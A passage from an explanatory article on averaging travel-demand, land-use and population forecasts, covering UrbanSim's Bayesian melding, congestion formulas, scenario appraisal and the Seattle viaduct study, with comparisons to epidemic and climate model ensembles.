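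Scaling to the national total passes any error in that total on to every area. One of the New Zealand national forecasts was 6.4% too low. Such shared errors matter for roads because a busy road serves many zones. If 100 equally large zones have independent population errors of about 10% each, the error in their total is only about 1%. But if a national forecast makes every zone's population 6% too low, the total is also 6% too low, and averaging models scaled to that forecast does not reduce the error.

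#### Choosing among many averages

The choice of which models to average can depend on luck. Wilson (2015), in *New Evaluations of Simple Models for Small Area Population Forecasts*, tested 10 models and 627 averages of them on areas in Australia, New Zealand, and England and Wales. The gains from averaging were modest. The average that did best on one set of data would probably do less well on another. But most of the best averages included a model that follows national growth and one that also reflects local growth, so their success was probably not only luck.

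*Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Subcounty Population Forecasts* (Rayer and Smith, 2010) also found that averages did well in Florida, both with and without the highest and lowest forecasts. Choosing a method according to each area's size and growth rate reduced errors a little further.

*Development and evaluation of probabilistic forecasting methods for small area populations* tests whether combining also improves forecast ranges, which should contain the later population of an Australian area 80% of the time. The ranges from individual methods were generally too narrow. Combining them brought the share of populations that fell within the range closer to 80%, but it still tended to be too low.

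### Weighting many runs of one land-use model

Planners use land-use models to predict how a new railway or a change in building rules would alter where people live, which population trends can't show. *Architecture for Modular Microsimulation of Real Estate Markets and Transportation* (Waddell, Garcia-Dorado and colleagues, 2018) describes one of these models, UrbanSim, in detail. UrbanSim represents every household, job and building in a region, and predicts year by year which households and firms move, where they go, what developers build and how prices change. It uses logit models for many of these choices, with homes or sites as the options instead of the car and the bus.

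Modellers usually check UrbanSim by starting it in a past year, running it to a later year with known data, and adjusting it until the results fit. Waddell and colleagues warn against adjusting too much. If the model puts too few households in a district because it underestimates the value of a nearby station, a modeller can correct the total by adding a constant that makes the district more attractive. But the model will still underestimate the value of the next station.

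A single adjusted run also gives no estimate of its likely error. In 2007 Hana Ševčíková, Adrian Raftery and Paul Waddell adapted a method called Bayesian melding to provide one.

1. Choose a past starting year and give each uncertain input, such as the growth in jobs or the effect of travel time on where people live, a distribution of plausible values.
2. Draw many sets of inputs from these distributions and run the model with each set to a later year for which there are data.
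3. Give each run a weight according to how closely it matches those data.
4. Continue the runs to a still later year and combine their results using the weights. Add extra uncertainty to allow for the errors found in step 3.
5. Compare the resulting ranges with what happened by that year.

Suppose that a zone had 1,000 households in the year used for the weights, and that three runs predicted 950, 1,000 and 1,100. If the model's typical error *s* is 50 households and a run misses by *d*, its weight is proportional to

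exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²).

This gives 0.61, 1 and 0.14, or weights of 35%, 57% and 8% after rescaling. If the runs predict 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400 households for the later year, the weighted forecast is about 1,180 and the simple average is about 1,230.

The modeller multiplies the values for all zones, so when there are many zones, small differences in fit can leave a few runs with nearly all the weight. She may therefore need many runs. Waddell and colleagues estimate that a 30-year run in yearly steps takes about five and a half hours for a region with 2.6 million households. At that speed, 100 runs would take one computer more than three weeks.

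Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell tested Bayesian melding on household numbers in the zones of Eugene and Springfield, Oregon. Its ranges contained about as many of the later outcomes as they should have. Ranges from repeated runs with the same inputs were too narrow, because those runs differed only in the chance events inside the model. The three researchers later applied Bayesian melding to the replacement of a highway viaduct in Seattle.

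As in a weather service's ensemble of runs from one model, any mistake in the equations affects every run. Weighting the runs by how well they fit the past can hide the mistake. For example, if UrbanSim underestimates how much people want to live near a station, the runs that assume unusually fast job growth nearby may fit best and get the most weight. Their forecasts could stay accurate while conditions are similar, then fail when the city opens a new line. The extra uncertainty added in step 4 covers only errors of the size the model had already made.

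### Choice models in later years

Mode choice models have a similar weakness, because a twenty-year forecast usually assumes that people will value time and money as people in the original survey did. Researchers can test this assumption by fitting a model to an old survey and using it to predict the choices in a later one. Fox and colleagues did this in 2014 with surveys of commuters in the Toronto area. According to Hess and van Cranenburgh, the results showed that a better specified model, for example one with more suitable variables, can improve both the fit to the old data and the predictions of later choices. In a separate study, Fox did not find the same benefit from mixed logit models.

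Hess and van Cranenburgh say there is little research on how well choice models carry over to later years. That research compares single models, not averages. The gains from averaging in Sydney, Yorkshire and London were all measured on predictions of other choices in the same survey. If people's attitudes to driving change over the next twenty years, every model fitted to today's survey will miss the change, and so will their average.

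### The missing test

Almost no one has compared the combined forecasts of several complete travel demand models, or several complete land-use models, with what happened years later. The evidence for averaging in long-range planning therefore comes mainly from population forecasts, which are only an input to those models.

Poor records are one reason. The National Academies found that obtaining old forecasts was the hardest part of their work and few agencies kept them systematically. More agencies have since started, and the database already held forecasts for thousands of projects that had not yet opened. But to test combinations, agencies would also have to keep the forecasts from models they decided not to use.

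Researchers could fit several travel models to data from 1995 and forecast 2015, rather than wait twenty years for those roads to open. They would run each model twice, once with the population, jobs and fuel prices that planners expected in 1995 and once with the actual figures. The difference between the two sets of forecasts would show how much of the error came from the shared inputs. The errors remaining with the actual figures would show whether the models tended to miss in the same direction, and so how much averaging could have helped.

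## Combining models that predict the effects of a policy

Even the test on 1995 data would compare the models only with what happened in the city. Nobody observes the effect of a policy directly, so a planner who combines models to estimate it can base the weights only on past errors in predicting ordinary travel. A model that predicts ordinary travel well may still estimate the effect of a policy badly, or predict no effect at all.

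### Models that leave out a response

When a planner averages a model that accounts for a policy with a trend that doesn't, the predicted effect shrinks, as in the earlier toll example. Suppose a city is considering a charge for every kilometre driven. A model that includes the price of driving predicts 12% fewer car trips, and a trend predicts no change. The simple average is a 6% reduction, so if the price model is right, averaging has added a bias of 6 percentage points.

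Estimating the weights from past errors could make the bias worse, because those errors come from years before the charge. Suppose that in those years the trend's errors had a standard deviation of 3%, the price model's had one of 6%, and the errors were uncorrelated. The best weights are then 0.8 on the trend and 0.2 on the price model, and the combination predicts a reduction of only 2.4%.

The trend can still help with the starting level. Suppose it predicts 100,000 car trips a day next year, and the price model predicts 110,000 without the charge and 96,800 with it. The planner can average the two forecasts without the charge to get 105,000, then apply the price model's 12% reduction to get 92,400. If she instead averaged the trend's 100,000 with the price model's 96,800, she would get 98,400.

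Models that respond to a policy can still differ in which responses they include. *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy* (Nair, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fee of $0.06 a mile in the Chicago area, using UrbanSim to predict where people would live and work and a travel model to predict their trips. The fee cut the distance driven in 2045 by 2.9% and drew activity towards the centre. Holding land use fixed changed the fee's effect by more than one percentage point in several counties, although the effects on counties were only about 3%.

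A planner who averaged the versions with and without land-use changes would keep half the effect of those changes. This makes sense only if she thinks the full version exaggerates that effect. She can't check this by comparing the two versions, because both are simulations. Even the full version holds the region's total population and jobs fixed, so it can't show the fee driving anyone out of the region.

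Weights that change with trip distance, like those of Hess and van Cranenburgh, address only part of the problem. Hess and van Cranenburgh consider only variables whose effects the models have already estimated, such as time and cost. A road charge that drivers treat like any other cost is therefore closer to what they tested than a first tram line is. They suggest that behavioural models may predict better in new conditions because theory limits the values their parameters can take, but they call this explanation tentative and did not test it.

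### Congestion and other non-linear steps

Even when every model responds to the policy, the result depends on the stage at which the planner takes the average. Many travel models calculate the time needed to drive along a road as the time on an empty road multiplied by

1 + 0.15 × (volume / capacity)⁴.

Suppose one model predicts a ratio of volume to capacity of 0.8 and another predicts 1.4. The formula adds 6% to the travel time in the first case and 58% in the second, so the mean delay is 32%. If the planner averages the ratios first, she gets 1.1, and the formula gives a delay of 22%. The results differ because the curve gets steeper as traffic grows, so raising the ratio from 1.1 to 1.4 adds more delay than lowering it from 1.1 to 0.8 removes. The size of the gap depends on the formula's parameters, which are conventionally 0.15 and 4. *Estimating road traffic impacts of commute mode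 shifts* fitted curves of this type separately to 74 US metropolitan areas.

The order of the steps also affects the estimated benefit of a policy. Suppose the city widens the road, raising its capacity by 25% without attracting extra traffic. The ratios fall to 0.64 and 1.12. For a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road, one model predicts a saving of 0.7 minutes and the other 6.8, an average of about 3.8. Averaging the ratios first gives a predicted saving of 2.6 minutes, almost a third less. The planner should therefore use each model to calculate the outcome she cares about, such as minutes saved, and then average the results.

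If each model has the same weight on every road, the averaged traffic flows into and out of a junction still balance. Suppose one model predicts that 1,000 vehicles will reach a junction, with 600 turning left and 400 right, and another predicts 1,400, with 700 turning each way. With equal weights, the averages are 1,200 arriving, 650 turning left and 550 turning right. If the weights are changed to 0.8 and 0.2 for the left turn only, the average turning left falls to 620, and the two turns total 1,170, which is 30 fewer than the number arriving.

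But averaged flows may not be an equilibrium, which most travel models define as a state where no driver can save time by changing route. Suppose drivers can take a direct road or a ring road. The direct road takes 10 minutes when empty, has a capacity of 1,000 vehicles an hour and follows the formula above. The ring road always takes 15 minutes.

| | Trips | Direct road | Ring road | Time on direct road |
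|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 11.5 minutes |
| Second model | 2,000 | 1,350 | 650 | 15 minutes |
| Averaged flows | 1,500 | 1,175 | 325 | 12.9 minutes |

Each model's forecast is an equilibrium, but the averaged flows are not, because 325 drivers take the ring road when they could save about 2 minutes on the direct road.

The planner could instead average the two models' trip numbers and assign the resulting 1,500 trips to the roads once. That gives an equilibrium, with about 1,350 vehicles on the direct road and a travel time of 15 minutes on both roads. But the two models' travel times, 11.5 and 15 minutes, average 13.25, so in this case averaging first overstates the delay. Averaged flows are good enough for some purposes, such as estimating wear on the road surface, but for travel times it is better to average the models' separate results.

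### Averaging models and averaging scenarios

Two models that forecast the same scenario estimate the same quantity, and the difference between their estimates reflects uncertainty about how people travel. A single model estimates a different quantity for each scenario. The table shows two models' forecasts of the minutes per trip that a new tunnel would save if the city grows quickly and if it grows slowly.

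| Scenario | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Slow growth | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the tunnel is worth its cost if it saves at least 4 minutes. By both models' predictions, it is well worth building if the city grows quickly and a waste of money if it doesn't. The city therefore has a reason to wait for the next census, or to buy the land now and build later. The average of all four figures is 5 minutes, which suggests that the city should build the tunnel but doesn't show this reason to delay.

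A planner can estimate a scheme's expected benefit by averaging across scenarios if she can defend the probabilities she gives them. A ministry that funds hundreds of small schemes may reasonably rank them this way, because its gains and losses partly even out. Averaging is not appropriate when the scenarios differ in the policy itself. If a city is deciding whether to introduce a road charge, a forecast halfway between charging and not charging doesn't describe any option open to it.

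#### Common scenarios in Britain

In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) provides a core scenario and seven common scenarios for testing transport schemes. National output in 2050 is 28% above the core assumption in the high-economy scenario and 21% below it in the low-economy one. The other five cover self-driving vehicles, a shift of growth away from London and the South-East, changes in habits such as home working, and two routes to cleaner transport.

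The toolkit tells analysts to give the scenarios equal prominence and to avoid suggesting that one is more likely than another. Its illustrative table gives a scheme's benefit-cost ratio (the value of its benefits divided by its cost) under each scenario. The ratio is 1.5 in the core scenario.

| Scenario | Benefit-cost ratio | Value for money |
|---|---|---|
| High economy | 2.1 | High |
| Regional | 2.0 | High |
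| Technology | 2.0 | High |
| Vehicle-led decarbonisation | 1.8 | Medium |
| Mode-balanced decarbonisation | 1.4 | Low |
| Behavioural change | 1.2 | Low |
| Low economy | 1.1 | Low |

The seven ratios average 1.66, which is medium value for money, but only one scenario falls in that category. The average would also give each scenario a one-in-seven chance, but the scenarios' equal prominence doesn't mean they are equally likely. The department chose them to test the analysis under extreme conditions, not as a random sample of futures. Analysts who design their own scenarios have to make them similarly extreme. If traffic grows by 20% in the core scenario, it should grow by no more than 10% in the lowest and at least 30% in the highest.

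The seven scenarios will probably change. In its *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025), the department reports that they do not work for all users and that newer data have made the 2022 versions out of date. It updated the figures but does not plan to publish another set in this format. It intends to keep a core scenario and some form of high and low scenarios while it develops new guidance over the next few years.

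Presenting scenarios separately still leaves the planner to decide which option is best. Rohr and Batley (2026), in *The use of scenarios in transport modelling and appraisal*, find broad agreement that infrastructure policy should be robust across plausible futures, but no agreed measure of robustness or number of scenarios. The choice of measure can change the decision. Suppose one scheme has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 in both a good and a bad scenario, and another has 2.1 in the good one and 1.1 in the bad one. The first has the better worst case, but a planner who wants to minimise her largest regret would choose the second, because its ratio is at most 0.4 below the alternative's, while the first's can be 0.6 below.

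#### Exploratory modelling in the United States

Exploratory modelling examines hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's Travel Model Improvement Program developed software for this, the Exploratory Modeling and Analysis Tool (TMIP-EMAT). The planner lists the uncertain inputs, the policy options and the outcomes she cares about, then runs her travel model for a limited set of combinations of inputs and policies. She fits a fast statistical approximation to the results and uses it to estimate the outcomes of many more combinations.

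The approximation matters because travel models are slow. Seattle's regional model took 16 hours per run in the study described below, so 1,000 runs would take one computer almost two years. With the approximation, the planner can look for the conditions under which a policy fails. She might find that a new bus line covers its costs unless fuel prices fall and more than a quarter of office workers stay at home.

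The planner can guard against mistakes in the travel model by adding a second model and treating the choice between them as another uncertainty. She can then check whether the policy fails under the same conditions in both models, without choosing weights for them.

### Replacing Seattle's viaduct

The forecast range for a policy's effect can be wide even when only a single figure reaches the public. A 2001 earthquake damaged Seattle's Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway that carried about 110,000 vehicles a day. Officials agreed in 2009 to replace it with a tunnel costing about $4.25 billion. Critics of a cheaper plan that relied on surface streets and public transport feared it would cause severe congestion.

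Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2011), in *Uncertain benefits*, estimated how much time replacing the viaduct would save. They compared a replacement of the same capacity with removing the viaduct in 2010 without improving the streets or public transport, which they describe as an unrealistically bad case. They simulated the region from 2000 to 2020, running UrbanSim for every year and a four-step travel model every five years. People and firms in the simulation could therefore move in response to the change.

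The study used a simplified form of Bayesian melding, which puts ranges around a model's forecasts by checking repeated runs against data. The travel model was too slow for many runs, and UrbanSim's results hardly changed with its uncertain inputs, so the study used only a few runs and weighted them equally. The runs all came from one system of models, not from rival models.

#### Minutes lost without the viaduct

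Ševčíková and colleagues predicted morning travel times in 2020 for 22 routes. On the 14 that did not use the viaduct, they found no sign that removing it would slow drivers. On the eight that did, the median increase ranged from 1.5 to 9.2 minutes and averaged 6.1. The 95% range included zero on all eight, but the University of Washington's *Razing Seattle's viaduct doesn't guarantee nightmare commutes, model says* (2011) reports that an increase of more than 20 minutes was plausible in a few cases.

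The eight positive medians are weaker evidence of a delay than eight independent results would be, because the routes overlap and an error on the viaduct section would affect them all. The state's own study had given a single figure for each of three routes, between 10 and 13 minutes. Two of these figures fell within the new ranges and one fell outside. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the state looked at an earlier year, modelled a surface boulevard with improvements, and assumed that people and firms would not move.

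The ranges depend on how Ševčíková and colleagues treated errors in the travel model. Its travel times for 2005 were about twice the measured ones, so they roughly halved all its predictions and allowed for a remaining error of about 14%. They estimated this correction from 14 trips on freeways, none of which used the viaduct. The correction also halves the predicted effect of removing the viaduct, so an increase of 12 minutes in the travel model becomes 6. If the model exaggerated normal travel times but predicted the extra delay correctly, the correction made the estimate of that delay worse.

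The width of the range also depends on whether the model makes the same error for both options. Suppose a model predicts that a trip will take 30 minutes with the viaduct and 36 without it, and each prediction has a typical error of 14%. If the two errors are unrelated, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −7 to 19 minutes. If the model is wrong by the same percentage for both, the range runs from about 4 to 8 minutes. Ševčíková and colleagues appear to have drawn the errors for the two options separately, which would help explain why every range included zero. Some errors, such as a wrong speed limit on a shared stretch of road, would surely affect both options.

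Ševčíková and colleagues also warn that the regional model lacked details of downtown streets, such as traffic signals and pedestrian crossings, and so may have underestimated congestion there. The state's model had this detail but lacked the land-use response. Averaging the two forecasts would have halved the effect of each feature. They suggest instead adding a detailed traffic simulation to their own system, so that one forecast would include both.

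Adrian Raftery told the University of Washington that policy debates are often about one end of a range, such as how bad things could get without an investment. Either side can cite a range that includes both zero and 20 minutes, but neither can claim certainty. The viaduct was still carrying traffic in 2011, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Alaskan Way Viaduct*, and the state later replaced it. Nobody will learn which estimate was best, because the researchers had simulated Seattle without a replacement.

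### Epidemic and climate models

Epidemiologists have combined policy models more systematically than transport planners have, and they can check the forecasts within months. In each round of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, between four and nine teams forecast cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same four scenarios. The scenarios might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. The hub averaged the teams' probability distributions separately for each scenario and, from the fourth round on, left out the highest and lowest values.

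Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored 14 rounds of forecasts. A forecast for a scenario can miss because the model is wrong or because the scenario never happened. To separate these causes, they dropped all weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant, then kept only the scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left about 31% of the scenario-week combinations.

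The combination was among the three most accurate forecasts in 39 of 42 comparisons and came first in 19, more often than any single model. Finishing in the top three is not very hard when only four teams take part, so the results for the ranges are more impressive. The combination's 95% ranges were still too narrow, containing about 79% of the outcomes, but those of a typical single model contained only about 40%.

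The combination's errors were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a forecast that nothing would change. But it correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant arrived. Planners want forecasts for twenty years, and a recession or a lasting rise in home working might upset their scenarios in the same way.

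It is hard to give every model the same scenario. In one round, the hub specified how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but the teams made different assumptions about how it changed in between. The forecasts disagreed widely and performed poorly. Transport models could diverge in the same way if two teams assumed 20% population growth, but one put the new residents in the centre and the other in distant suburbs.

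Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the combination correctly predicted the difference between scenarios with and without an intervention, though they point out that this difference is what matters for deciding whether to intervene. The hub's forecasts informed the decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages in 2022, but nobody could observe the same autumn without that recommendation.

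Estimating weights was not always worthwhile, even when outcomes were available weekly. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied a sister project that forecast one to four weeks ahead. Some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so past accuracy was an unreliable guide. They recommend the equally weighted median of all the forecasts, unless some models have a stable record of doing well. Transport planners rarely have such a record for any kind of policy.

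#### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate researchers also keep scenarios separate. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research centres run their models with the same sets of assumptions about emissions, and researchers usually average the models' results within each set. They do not average results for high emissions with results for rapid cuts, because governments want to know the difference between the two.

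Many of these models share computer code for the atmosphere or the ocean, or represent clouds with similar simplified equations, so counting them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Suppose six models predict how much warming a policy would prevent by 2100. Four are versions of the same model and predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 degrees. The other two predict 0.4 and 0.6. The simple average is 0.83 degrees. A researcher who first averages the four related models, then gives that average the same weight as each of the other two predictions, gets 0.67 degrees.

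Either figure could be closer to the truth, since the four related models may be the more accurate ones. But the simple average gives one research group two-thirds of the weight only because others copied its code. The same problem arises when three consultants use the same commercial software with the same values of time.

### Cost, explanation and accountability

The most practical objection to combining policy models is the time and money it takes. To compare outcomes with and without a scheme under a core scenario and seven others, a planner must run each model 16 times. If three models each take 16 hours a run, all the runs take 32 days on one computer. Building and maintaining the models costs much more than running them.

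Sharing software can reduce the work of combining models. According to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, common software for collecting, combining and scoring forecasts means that each epidemic project does not have to write its own. Transport agencies could also share software, although each region would still need its own data. Hess and van Cranenburgh conclude that analysts also need not perfect each model, because their combination fitted about equally well even when some of its components fitted worse. However, that result concerns choices like those already observed. A model that poorly specifies how people respond to price could still distort the predicted effect of a charge.

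The effort should also depend on how much is at stake. The Department for Transport asks for less analysis of small schemes than of large ones. A month of computing adds little to the cost of a $4 billion tunnel, but it would be far too much for a new roundabout.

Explaining the result is harder for a policy than for an ordinary forecast, because people want to know why traffic will fall as well as by how much. Suppose two models both predict that a charge will remove 10,000 car trips, but in one the drivers switch to the bus and in the other they stop making the trip. The city would need thousands of extra bus seats in the first case, and shops might lose customers in the second. Averaging the totals gives 10,000 again and hides this disagreement. Hess and van Cranenburgh also concede that averaging makes the analysis more complex and leaves any machine learning components as hard to interpret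 as before.

The planner can partly meet this objection by publishing each model's forecast and explaining in words what the travellers in it do.

Combining models can also make it less clear who is accountable for the forecast. At a public inquiry, an objector can ask the team behind a single model to defend its assumptions, but with a combination, each team can blame the others. An official who wants a road built could also add a favourable model or adjust the weights. Using a single model doesn't prevent manipulation either, because the official can pick the one that favours the road, and then nobody sees the others. Agreeing on the models and weights before anyone knows the results, and keeping every forecast afterwards, would make both kinds of manipulation harder. Equal weights also help, because they leave less to adjust.

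### When a combination is defensible

The planner should check that each model responds to the policy and includes the main ways people could react before she averages the forecasts. She can do a quick check by doubling the charge in each model. If the predicted number of trips doesn't change, the model can help estimate the starting number of trips but not the policy's effect. She should base any unequal weights on evidence about similar responses, such as how well each model predicts what happened after an earlier rise in fares or fuel prices, rather than on its fit to ordinary traffic counts.

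The models also need the same scenario, specified in enough detail to cover where the new residents live, what else the city builds, and whether it spends the revenue from the charge on buses. Otherwise part of the difference between their forecasts comes from their inputs, and the planner may mistake it for uncertainty about how drivers respond.

Finally, she should report each model's result alongside the average. Suppose the city can avoid widening a road only if a charge removes at least 10,000 car trips a day. One model predicts that the charge will cut trips by 12%, and the other predicts 8%.

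| Scenario and model | Trips without charge | Trips with charge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, first model | 120,000 | 105,600 | 14,400 |
| Fast growth, second model | 110,000 | 101,200 | 8,800 |
| Fast growth, average | 115,000 | 103,400 | 11,600 |
| Slow growth, first model | 100,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| Slow growth, second model | 95,000 | 87,400 | 7,600 |
| Slow growth, average | 97,500 | 87,700 | 9,800 |

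According to the first model, the charge is sufficient whether or not the city grows quickly. According to the second, it is insufficient in both scenarios. The decision therefore depends on how strongly drivers respond to the price, and the council could learn more about that by introducing the charge on a few roads first. If the council saw only the models' average result for each scenario, it would conclude that the charge works if the city grows quickly and narrowly fails if it doesn't, so it might commission a better population forecast instead.
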